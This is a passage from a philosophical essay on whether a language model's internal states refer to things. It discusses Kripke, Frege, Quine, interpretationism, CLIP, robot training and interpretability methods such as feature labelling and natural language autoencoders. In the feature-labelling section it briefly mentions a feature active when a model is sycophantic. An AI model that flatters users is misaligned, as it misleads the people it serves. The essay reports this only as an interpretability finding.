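The view in the first column implies that the sentence about the rivers is true, which is hard to accept. In 1977, Kripke described a similar case involving people. Two people see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks, "What is Jones doing?" and the other answers, "Raking the leaves." Kripke held that the name "Jones" still refers to Jones in their language, although in another sense they are talking about Smith. So even when people speak, a word can refer to something other than what the speaker has in mind.

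The view in the second column doesn't easily explain the copied name, because nothing about the copying state is specific to Paris. A defender could say that only states devoted to one name inherit its referent. But the view would still imply that the Lake Tern state's referent changed when people renamed a reservoir, even though the model's weights stayed the same and everything the model had learned came from the old lake.

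Assuming separate sources gives the most natural results for the first two cases. The lake case is more debatable, because the model could be like a traveller who comes home after many years and still uses the name in the old way. The word would then refer to the old lake too. If the sources are separate, we also need to explain why words and states usually agree. For famous cities, training could explain this, since texts about Paris shaped both the model's Paris state and its use of the word.

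### Is an entity's state like a word?

Some of a model's states are clearly not tied to a name in one language, which makes it less plausible that they get their referents from words. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to mentions of it in several languages and to pictures of it. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. Some features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the feature for "small" with one for "hot", the model answered with the word for "cold" in each language. But smallness and heat are properties rather than entities, and Gopal and colleagues found that recognising a person's two names can depend heavily on the script.

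Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for states that a model is ready to put into words. They measured how small changes to an activation vector *h* at layer ℓ and token *t* affect the final layer's vectors at that token and later ones, and averaged the effects over 1,000 prompts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), where t′ ≥ t

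Multiplying an activation vector by J(ℓ) and then applying the model's usual last step gives a ranking of words. The top words are those the vector tends to make the model write at some point, not necessarily next. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of a sport, "Soccer" ranked highly just before the model named it. Swapping the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby".

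They also recorded a vector for each of many concepts, using prompts that asked the model to talk about that concept, and split each vector into a combination of 16 word directions and a remainder. The word-related part accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance. But when they swapped concepts using this part, the new answer was among the model's five most probable in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they used the remainder at the same strength.

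The model's reports about a concept therefore seem to depend on a small, word-like part of its state, though it may still use the rest for other tasks. It can apparently use a property even when the property's name does not rank highly. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the next word, it gave a suitable adjective, although "adjective" did not rank highly at any point in the passage. The word did rank highly when the model was asked to name the part of speech.

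The method's design favours word-like states because each direction corresponds to a single token. In its basic form it has no direction for "Golden Gate Bridge", so it may miss the names of many entities. Even a state that makes the model likely to produce "Paris" need not get its referent from the word, since a person's thought about the city can also lead them to say "Paris" without getting its referent from the word.

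### The morning star and the evening star

Gottlob Frege pointed out in 1892 that "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but that learning that the morning star is the evening star is informative. The two phrases present Venus in different ways, and Frege called the way a phrase presents its referent its sense. Paperno (2026), in *Frege in the (Residual) Stream*, argues that researchers can find information about words, senses and referents in a model's activation vectors.

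His main example is a study he did with Yingjin Song and Albert Gatt on vision-language models, which process pictures as well as text. The models had to say, for example, whether a red circle was to the left or right of a blue square. Swapping the two shapes in the picture alone, or in the question alone, should reverse the answer.

The researchers found directions for a shape's position and a separate direction for its role in the question. When they changed the position information at the shapes' names, the model's judgement of left and right flipped in up to 75–94% of cases. Paperno treats position as a property of the referent and role as part of the sense.

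This is good evidence that the models represent the scene separately from its description. It is weaker evidence of reference, because a state can encode a shape's position without being about that shape, just as a seat number doesn't refer to the person sitting there. Frege thought that different people can grasp the same sense, so on his view a vector in one model could at most be the vehicle of a sense.

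Paperno proposes a further experiment that could help show whether reference starts with a model's words or its internal states. Researchers would show a model the same red circle among different shapes, so that "the circle" is sometimes enough to identify it and "the red circle" is sometimes necessary. They could then check whether the model settles which object to describe before it settles how to describe it. If it does, its words could get their referents from an earlier state. If the model first produces a description from patterns in text, and the referent is whatever fits that description, that would favour the view that reference starts with words.

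Learning from pictures may also improve how a model handles text. The vision-language model LLaVA answered 66.1% of questions about a scene correctly when given only a written description of it, compared with 47.3% for the language model it is built on. Paperno tentatively suggests that pictures made its representations of positions and roles more precise. The extra training may have helped in other ways, for example by including more questions about where things are.

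### Spider-Man and the rat's map

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pictures paired with captions. One network turns each picture into a vector and another does the same for each caption. For a batch of N pairs, training reduces

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [exp(s(Iᵢ, Tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(Iᵢ, Tⱼ)/τ)]

together with a matching term that starts from the captions. Here s(Iᵢ, Tⱼ) is the cosine similarity between picture *i* and caption *j*, and τ controls how much differences in similarity matter. The loss falls as each picture's vector becomes more similar to its own caption's vector than to the others.

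Gabriel Goh and colleagues reported in 2021 that one neuron in CLIP responded to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of him and images of the word "spider". Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues had found a similar cell in a patient's brain in 2005. It responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name, so neither the cell nor the CLIP neuron depended on a single name or image.

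But Goh and colleagues also stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Training rewards whatever helps match pictures to captions, and if a picture contains the word "iPod", its caption probably mentions an iPod. CLIP's state for iPods could therefore be about iPods, or about iPods and their labels, which is the same ambiguity as in the frog and bee examples.

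Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that CLIP's states don't refer. CLIP is trained to link picture vectors to text vectors, and they see nothing in that training that would give a state the function of tracking things in the world. This is hard to reconcile with their view of Othello-GPT. If predicting moves can select for states that track a board, matching pictures to captions could select for states that track what is in a picture, since captions usually describe that. They could reply that a game's strict rules leave a model fewer shortcuts than photographs do.

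The place cells in a rat's hippocampus also get their content without words or captions. What a cell's activity represents depends on which map the rat is using. If researchers move the rat to another room, the cell may respond to an unrelated spot there or stop firing. The binding vectors in a language model similarly link different individuals in different conversations. The rat, though, is in the place its cells represent and will miss its food if the map is wrong, while mislabeling an apple has no comparable consequence for CLIP.

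### Recording everything a person perceives

To show that perception alone is not enough for reference, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant called the Sensorigraph. Millions of people have it from birth, and it records everything they see, hear and feel and every movement they make. Developers train a network, the S-model, to predict the next few seconds of a recording from what came before. The S-model could generate recordings that nobody could tell apart from real ones.

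The S-model's representation of an apple would be linked to the look, taste and weight of apples, but the S-model has never touched one. Like a language model, it only predicts data that people produced by interacting with the world. The recordings contain far more information about apples than text does, but Coelho Mollo and Millière regard this as a difference of degree.

The example illustrates the difference between sensorimotor and referential grounding, but it is less clear that it shows a lack of reference. Someone who thinks a language model's states can be about apples has even more reason to think the S-model's states can be. Someone who rejects the first claim can also reject the second.

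### Robots that learn from what happens

A robot can act on real apples without every part of it representing them. In a 2022 system called SayCan, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps, and other programs control the robot's movements. The language model learned nothing from whether the robot succeeded. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore think that the robot's body gives the model's states no new connection to apples. One could still say that the whole system refers to apples. Coelho Mollo and Millière's Brains Blog post leaves open whether content belongs to a base model, to one module or to a larger system of models and tools.

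They think a virtual agent that Felix Hill and colleagues trained in 2020 does better. The agent explored a simulated room, and when it looked at an unfamiliar object it received a sentence such as "This is a dax." The researchers then moved the objects, asked the agent to pick up a dax, and rewarded it only if it chose the right one. Training therefore selected states that helped the agent connect the new name to the object. But the objects were virtual, so the agent's states could at most refer to things in the simulation.

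Newer systems apply similar ideas to physical robots. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which they call vision-language-action models. Developers train these models on camera images, instructions, the positions of the robot's joints and records of movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière think at least some of the resulting internal states survive training because they help the robot choose actions that succeed.

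How well this works depends on the training. Robots often learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. Like pre-training on text, this rewards matching the example, whether or not the robot's movement would have lifted the cup. If developers instead reward the robot for lifting the cup, the reward depends on the cup and not on anyone's description of it. An internal state that helps the robot locate the cup then has a function that involves the cup fairly directly.

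Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that neither multimodality (the ability to process several kinds of input) nor embodiment is necessary or sufficient for reference. The robot system SayCan provides a good case that a body isn't sufficient. It is harder to show that neither is necessary, because that requires a text-only model whose states refer. Their main candidates are models fine-tuned on human ratings, but critics reply that such ratings select for tracking people's beliefs.

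### This cup and no other

One can object that perception singles out objects in a way that no amount of text can. In 1959 the philosopher Peter Strawson considered the possibility that a distant part of the universe exactly duplicates ours. It would contain a second Paris, and every description of the city would fit both. A person standing in one of them could still think "this city" and mean only that one. A text-only model can't do this, so its Paris vector might refer to any city that fits the descriptions.

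People who argue that a model's representations refer can appeal to causal history, as in the Twin Earth thought experiment, because nobody in the second Paris contributed to the training text. Humans also rely on causal history when they think about Peano, whom they can't point to.

One possible objection is that people connect thoughts about things they have never perceived to things they have. Someone who has never seen Peano has seen books, Italians or a map of Turin, and knows their own position relative to those things. A text-only model has no such perceptions to start from. This difference is real, but it isn't obvious why a chain that leads back to Peano must pass through something that the most recent person or model in it has seen.

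The objection is more convincing for thoughts that depend on what is in front of someone. Suppose a robot sees two identical cups and tracks the one on the left as a person slides both across a table. The robot can have an internal state about that cup, and no description that fits both cups could replace it. Text learned before the cups existed can't connect the state to that cup. A chatbot that receives live video of the table might have a state like this during the conversation, because the cup is causing the relevant part of its input.

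Perception can lose track of particular things too. In 1998 William Skaggs and Bruce McNaughton let rats move between two identical-looking boxes. Many place cells responded at corresponding spots in both boxes, while others responded differently in each. A robot that looks away while someone swaps the cups may have a state that no longer clearly refers to either cup. Perception adds a way to keep track of a thing while it is in view, whereas names let people refer to things long after that contact has ended.

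### Contents that match no human concept

If a model's states have contents that match no human concept, as Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest they might, researchers would need a way to recognise them. People can lack a word for something and still have the concepts to describe it. A robot might have one state for everything that will slip if its gripper closes at a certain speed, including wet glasses and silk shirts. English has no single word for these things, but the previous sentence describes them. People couldn't pick out a truly unfamiliar content with the concepts they have, at least not without a lot of training.

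It isn't enough that researchers fail to find a label for a feature, since they may have missed a simple description, or the feature may combine several familiar but unrelated things. The word rankings that Gurnee and colleagues used would help little, because they can describe a state only by listing tokens.

Coelho Mollo and Millière say that any good theory of content for neural networks should distinguish content from correlation, explain errors, identify which internal states carry content, and help predict the effects of interventions. Evidence that a state has an unfamiliar content would have to meet the same demands. The proposed content should predict what happens when researchers change the state in new situations, better than any combination of familiar concepts they can find. It should also specify when the state is wrong.

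Another kind of evidence would be people learning the concept from the model. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and selected ones that seemed new compared with human games. Four grandmasters studied positions that illustrated the concepts, and then did better at finding AlphaZero's moves in similar positions. This suggests that a system can have useful concepts that experts lack but can partly learn. But the study had only four players, and practice may explain some of their improvement. AlphaZero also differs from a language model in that it learned by playing against itself, not from text shaped by human concepts.

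A model might draw the boundaries between particular entities differently than people do. Suppose its Paris vector combines the city, the French government and a football club. Researchers could fine-tune the model on documents saying that the club has moved to Lyon, then check whether it also places the government there. They would need to check where it places the Louvre and other French clubs, because fine-tuning often changes answers about related subjects. If the model placed the government in Lyon but kept the Louvre in Paris, it would be treating the club and the government as one thing. If it kept the government in Paris too, the club and the government would probably be separate things that share a vector.

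## Is there a fact about what a representation refers to, or does the interpreter decide?

Testing whether a Paris vector combines a city, a government and a football club makes sense only if the vector has a definite content. Some philosophers doubt that it must have one. They argue that several contents might fit everything a system does, and that there may be no further fact about which is right.

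### Rabbits and rabbit parts

In 1960 the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist studying a language that no outsider had ever translated. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". In later tests, the speaker agrees to "Gavagai?" when a rabbit is in view and disagrees when none is, which supports the translation. But whenever a rabbit is in view, so are its attached parts and a brief stage of its life, and the word might refer to any of these. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a rabbit part.

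The linguist could point at the ears, then at the tail, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" seems to rule out that "gavagai" refers to rabbit parts, but only if the linguist has correctly translated the words for "is the same as". If those words mean "belongs to the same animal as", a speaker whose word refers to rabbit parts would also say yes. Quine argued that the linguist can always keep a rival translation by translating other words differently.

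Gareth Evans replied in 1975 that combinations of words narrow the choice of translation. If "gavagai" referred to rabbit parts, a speaker should agree to "white gavagai" on seeing a brown rabbit with one white foot. The linguist could again keep the translation by taking "white" to mean "part of a white animal", but each such change makes the translation more roundabout. Evans's supporters think this is evidence against the translation, while Quine's followers think it only makes the translation less convenient.

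*Model-Based Semantics* (Salis, 2025) mentions Quine's view that verbal behaviour is all the evidence interpreters have. On that view, the evidence plausibly doesn't settle reference. Quine also made the stronger claim that there is no further fact about reference. Someone who thinks history determines reference can reject that claim and still accept that the evidence leaves reference open. But history doesn't help much in deciding whether a word refers to rabbits or to their parts, since a chain of uses that leads back to a rabbit also leads back to its parts.

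### The best overall interpretation

Other philosophers took the interpreter's task as a guide to what content is. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, traces the idea through Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett. Davidson's interpreter has only a person's behaviour to go on, and must work out the person's beliefs and the meanings of their words at the same time. To start, the interpreter assumes that the person is mostly right about their surroundings, which Davidson called the principle of charity. Lewis gave his interpreter every physical fact about a man called Karl, including those about his brain. Dennett asked when it is useful to predict a system by treating it as having beliefs and goals, as we do when we say that a chess computer wants to protect its queen.

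Interpretationism turns this method into a theory. According to *The Inscrutability of Reference* (John Robert Gareth Williams, 2005), interpretationists about language hold that the best semantic theory fixes the semantic facts. Applied to a model, interpretationism implies that the Paris vector refers to the city if the interpretation that makes the best sense of the whole model assigns the city to it.

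"Best" usually involves a trade-off. Lederman and Mahowald give the example of someone buying a cup of coffee. An explanation in terms of cells would be far more complicated than one in terms of wanting coffee, without predicting enough more about what the person would do in other circumstances to make up for it. The trade-off for an interpretation *I* could be sketched as

score(I) = accuracy(I) − λ · complexity(I)

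where λ is how much simplicity counts. Nobody has defined these quantities for a whole person or model, but the formula shows how an interpretationist could answer Quine. Translating "gavagai" as "rabbit part" may be just as accurate as translating it as "rabbit", but it is more complicated, so it gets a lower score.

### Interpreting a language model

Chalmers proposes a version of Lewis's task for computers. The interpreter receives a model's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its surroundings, and works out the model's propositional attitudes, which are attitudes towards something that can be true or false, such as believing that the Golden Gate Bridge is large. Lewis admitted that nobody could carry out his task for Karl in practice, but researchers have nearly all the computational facts about a language model.

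The aim is a running log of a system's attitudes. An entry for a chess program might record the goal of winning and 80% confidence that a certain queen move will achieve it. A list of active features would not be enough, because features for "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the model was representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to.

Chalmers relies on more than interpretationism. He distinguishes theories that appeal to the information a state carries from theories that appeal to how the system uses it, and counts interpretationism among the theories of use. He thinks theories of use handle abstract concepts fairly well but often leave content indeterminate.

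Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein apply interpretationism to chatbots in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. The best evidence that chatbots have beliefs and desires comes from coding agents, which divide a task into steps, run tests and change the plan when it fails. But a small change in wording can alter a chatbot's behaviour so much that it is hard to find one set of goals that explains it. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent, or that a stable goal such as pleasing the user might explain the variation. They consider the evidence inconclusive.

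Even a clear result would not assign a referent to any vector. On this view behaviour is what matters, so a chatbot could count as believing that the Louvre is in Paris without having a single state that stands for Paris. To assign referents to individual vectors, an interpretationist needs something like Lewis's version, which lets the interpreter look inside the system. If each conversation involves a separate agent, the interpretationist must also decide whether a vector gets its content from that agent or from the model that all the conversations share.

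In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue that what determines content in AI will differ to some extent from what determines it in people. If so, an interpreter would have to decide which facts an interpretation should fit before looking for the interpretation that fits them best. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Cappelen and Dever argued more directly in 2025 that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions.

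In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers avoids part of this dispute by speaking of quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief if one can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. One could define quasi-reference the same way, and the Paris vector would probably have it. This would let researchers continue their work but leave open whether the vector really refers.

### Does content depend on an observer?

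If interpretation determines reference, the vectors in a model that nobody studies would seem to refer to nothing. Two researchers who interpreted the same vector differently might both be right. Interpretationism would then rule out the meaning that Harnad wanted a machine's symbols to have independently of any interpreter.

Interpretationists answer that the best interpretation may be one that nobody has made. Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A chair has a centre of gravity whether or not anyone calculates it, although nobody could find it by taking the chair apart. Likewise, which interpretation is best depends on what the system does and would do. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) adds that, for interpretationists, the conditions for belief and desire are publicly observable, so people who disagree can examine the same facts.

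This is a good answer to the worry about actual observers, but content may still depend on the standards for a good interpretation. If one interpretation is both simpler and more accurate than its rivals, it is the best whatever the value of λ. The interpretation that assigns Paris rather than Lyon to the Paris vector is probably like this. But an interpretation that assigns the established use of the name "Paris" to the vector might predict the model's output slightly better than one that assigns the city, because it covers cases where most writers are wrong, while giving a more roundabout account of what the model writes about rivers and museums. Which of these two is better could then depend on λ, and nothing about the model determines λ.

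An interpretationist can accept that there is no fact in such cases. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the similar possibility that language models are so unlike familiar minds that there is no determinate fact about how our existing concepts apply to them. If so, they suggest, it might be better to ask which new concepts to design.

### A map of Lisbon in Brussels

A map of Lisbon represents Lisbon no matter who holds it, even though the map has no mind. Ruyant treats language models as tools of the same kind, which people use to draw conclusions about something else. What such a tool represents might depend on what it resembles, what its users intend, or norms for using it properly.

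Resemblance alone can't settle what a map represents, because a badly drawn map of Lisbon is still a map of Lisbon. Users' intentions can't settle it either. A tourist who tries to find her way around Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing it, which would be impossible if a map represented whatever its user wanted. Ruyant therefore favours the view that representation depends on norms, which a tool's makers, institutions or established practice can set.

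Ruyant argues that, under the norms for language models, they represent text. If the input is "Venus is a" and the output is "planet", the output could stand for a type of astronomical object or for an English word. He prefers the second reading, partly because many tokens are only pieces of words, and a piece of the word "planet" doesn't stand for a piece of a planet. Developers also train these systems on text and call them models of language. On his account, a conversation with a chatbot is a fiction in which the output helps the user imagine how a conversation would go by the developers' standards. He considers it misuse to take the output as a direct description of the world.

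The point about tokens doesn't apply to vectors, because models combine the pieces of a name into one state. Norms can also change. Many people now ask chatbots for facts, and developers train them to answer correctly, so describing the world may already be part of chatbots' established purpose. A use that vendors promote and the public adopts is hard to distinguish from a norm, though Ruyant thinks vendors are encouraging misuse.

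His account also barely applies to a single vector, because most users don't know such vectors exist. Researchers could create a norm for a vector by using it as an instrument, for example to flag every conversation about the Golden Gate Bridge. The vector would then represent the bridge for the researchers, but the model would work exactly as before.

### Reference as a set of abilities

Rhee leaves less to the interpreter, because anyone can test the abilities that make up a referential profile. These include telling similar cases apart, recognising the same thing again, drawing the right conclusions and continuing a conversation sensibly. Students may follow a physics lesson through a diagram, the algebra or the memory of an experiment. They can still discuss the lesson, because these routes lead to the same quantities and relations.

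In a model, the prompt has to elicit the relevant part of the profile. "The Louvre is located in" requires information about museums, while "Paris, Texas" requires a different profile. Rhee argues that chains of use don't explain how a model selects the right associations in context.

Abilities come in degrees, so on this account reference might too. Qwen2.5-7B recognised far more pairs of names as belonging to the same person in Latin letters than in Devanagari, so it might have a fuller profile for a person in Latin script. However, abilities don't rule out Quine's rival interpretations, because a speaker who can reidentify rabbits can also reidentify collections of attached rabbit parts.

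### How a feature gets its label

Researchers face a practical version of Quine's problem whenever they name a feature. Sparse autoencoders aren't trained to produce features that people can understand. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe how a person or a language model names a feature after training by looking at the inputs on which it is most active and writing down what those inputs have in common. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated this in 2023 for neurons in GPT-2.

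To score a label, another model reads only the label and some text, and predicts how active the feature is at each token. The score is essentially the correlation between the predicted activations pₜ and the real ones aₜ:

score = Σₜ (aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √[Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² · Σₜ (pₜ − p̄)²]

Here ā and p̄ are averages. A perfect label scores 1, and a useless one scores about 0. Bills and colleagues acknowledged that a label can score high even if it describes something that merely goes along with what the feature does. Such a label may fail on new data.

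In Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, just under half of the features seemed interpretable, but Chalmers points out that Claude itself did much of the interpreting. He also doubts that every label names something the model represents. For example, one feature is active when the model is sycophantic. A person can flatter someone without thinking about flattery, so the feature may help the model flatter without representing flattery.

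### Three labels for one feature

A feature might have an activation of 10 on six inputs: two live camera images of the Golden Gate Bridge, two old photographs of it and two sentences that contain its name. Its activation might be 0 on six other inputs about cooking and football. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" predicts all twelve activations. So do "suspension bridges" and "sights of San Francisco", because the sample contains no other examples of either.

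The table gives each label's new score after we add two photographs, one of the Brooklyn Bridge, where the activation is 4, and one of Alcatraz, where it is 0. The scores assume that each label predicts 10 for whatever it covers and 0 for everything else. The table also shows what each label predicts in an intervention like the one Yona and colleagues used. In this intervention, the researcher replaces the name in a question with X and sets the feature at X to the strength it normally has in texts about the bridge.

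| Label | Score on 12 inputs | Score on 14 inputs | "Which city is X in?" | "What kind of structure is X?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 1.00 | 0.98 | San Francisco | A bridge |
| Suspension bridges | 1.00 | 0.95 | No particular city | A bridge |
| Sights of San Francisco | 1.00 | 0.83 | San Francisco | No particular kind |

The new photographs are evidence against the label "sights of San Francisco" but barely help us choose between the other two. This matters for the real feature, because Chalmers notes that other bridges can activate it. The question about the city should help more with that choice.

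A general feature for suspension bridges might also lead to "San Francisco", because the Golden Gate Bridge is such a famous one. The researcher can check this with a prompt that conflicts with one of the labels. If the prompt states that X crosses the East River in New York, a feature for suspension bridges should make "Brooklyn Bridge" more probable, whereas a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge should make "Golden Gate Bridge" more probable, even though that contradicts the prompt.

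If all these tests favour the label "Golden Gate Bridge", the feature carries information about that bridge in particular and the model uses it, as two of Harding's criteria require. But the label could still mean either the bridge itself or what people write about it, and both readings predict every answer in the top row.

### Descriptions that rebuild a vector

Natural language autoencoders replace short labels with a few phrases of ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced them in 2026, and Šekrst and Geld explain how they work. The method uses two adapted copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector *h* where a word's starting vector would normally go, and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ. Training rewards the pair for bringing ĥ close to *h*,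 and researchers measure success as

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average vector and E means the average over test cases. As with R², a value of 1 means a perfect match. For three Claude models, the values were about 0.6 to 0.8.

The objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. To keep the description readable, the developers first train the verbaliser on Claude's summaries of the text before each vector, then penalise the verbaliser for drifting from that style. Without these steps, the two copies could develop a code that people can't read.

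Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can identify a vector without explaining what it does. In their example, a state is described as active at words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as reflecting the model's decision to soften bad news. The first part of the description may be enough to rebuild the vector. Replacing the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that it changed the rebuilt vector, ĥ.

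They make the same point about the experiment in which a model named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, and in an idealised case both would rebuild the vector equally well, but only the first description indicates how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. The intervention that made the model answer "Sacramento" provided the evidence that the state plays this role.

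Results from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues support the argument. Removing a true claim about the input text from a description hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one. But removing a false claim hurt more when the claim was related to the text, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness rather than truth. Both trends were noisy. The rate of invented details also did not fall during training.

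None of this shows that the descriptions are usually wrong. In one test, a description of the model's state partway through a rhyming couplet indicated that the model planned to end with "rabbit". Researchers changed the word to "mouse" in the description, calculated how this changed the reconstructed vector and added the difference to the model's state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that the word picked out a real state, but say that the intervention, not the reconstruction score, tested what the state does. They want researchers to report claims about a state's role separately and mark them as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already recommend checking descriptions by other methods.

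Like a short label, a description that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge leaves open whether the vector represents the bridge or its name.

### Disputes that remain after testing

Researchers could run every useful test on the bridge feature, agree on all the results, and still disagree about whether it refers to the bridge or to the bridge's attached parts. This disagreement would matter little, because the model would be right or wrong about the same things either way.

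It matters more whether the feature is about the bridge or about what people have written about it. If the authorities repainted the bridge blue after training, the model would still call it orange. As with the museum that moved to Lyon, this would be an error only if the feature is about the bridge itself. The model would write the same sentence whichever one the feature is about, so nothing inside the model could show which description is correct.

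Researchers could also agree on what happens inside the model and disagree about whether facts outside it help determine what its representations refer to. Søgaard classifies positions on the semantics of language models partly by whether they trace reference to internal or external causes, and no experiment on the model's activations can settle which is right. Chalmers suggests that researchers can often avoid the choice by describing contents in terms that depend less on the environment, such as "the clear liquid around here" for water. This is harder with particular things, because a description like "the orange suspension bridge in San Francisco" still contains the name of a city, and what that name refers to is part of the dispute.

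Quine would say that once we have listed every interpretation that fits equally well, there is nothing left to find out. A defender of inheritance would say there is still a fact about what the representation refers to, determined by the history of the name. Both would make the same predictions about the model, including what it will write when someone asks about the bridge's colour.
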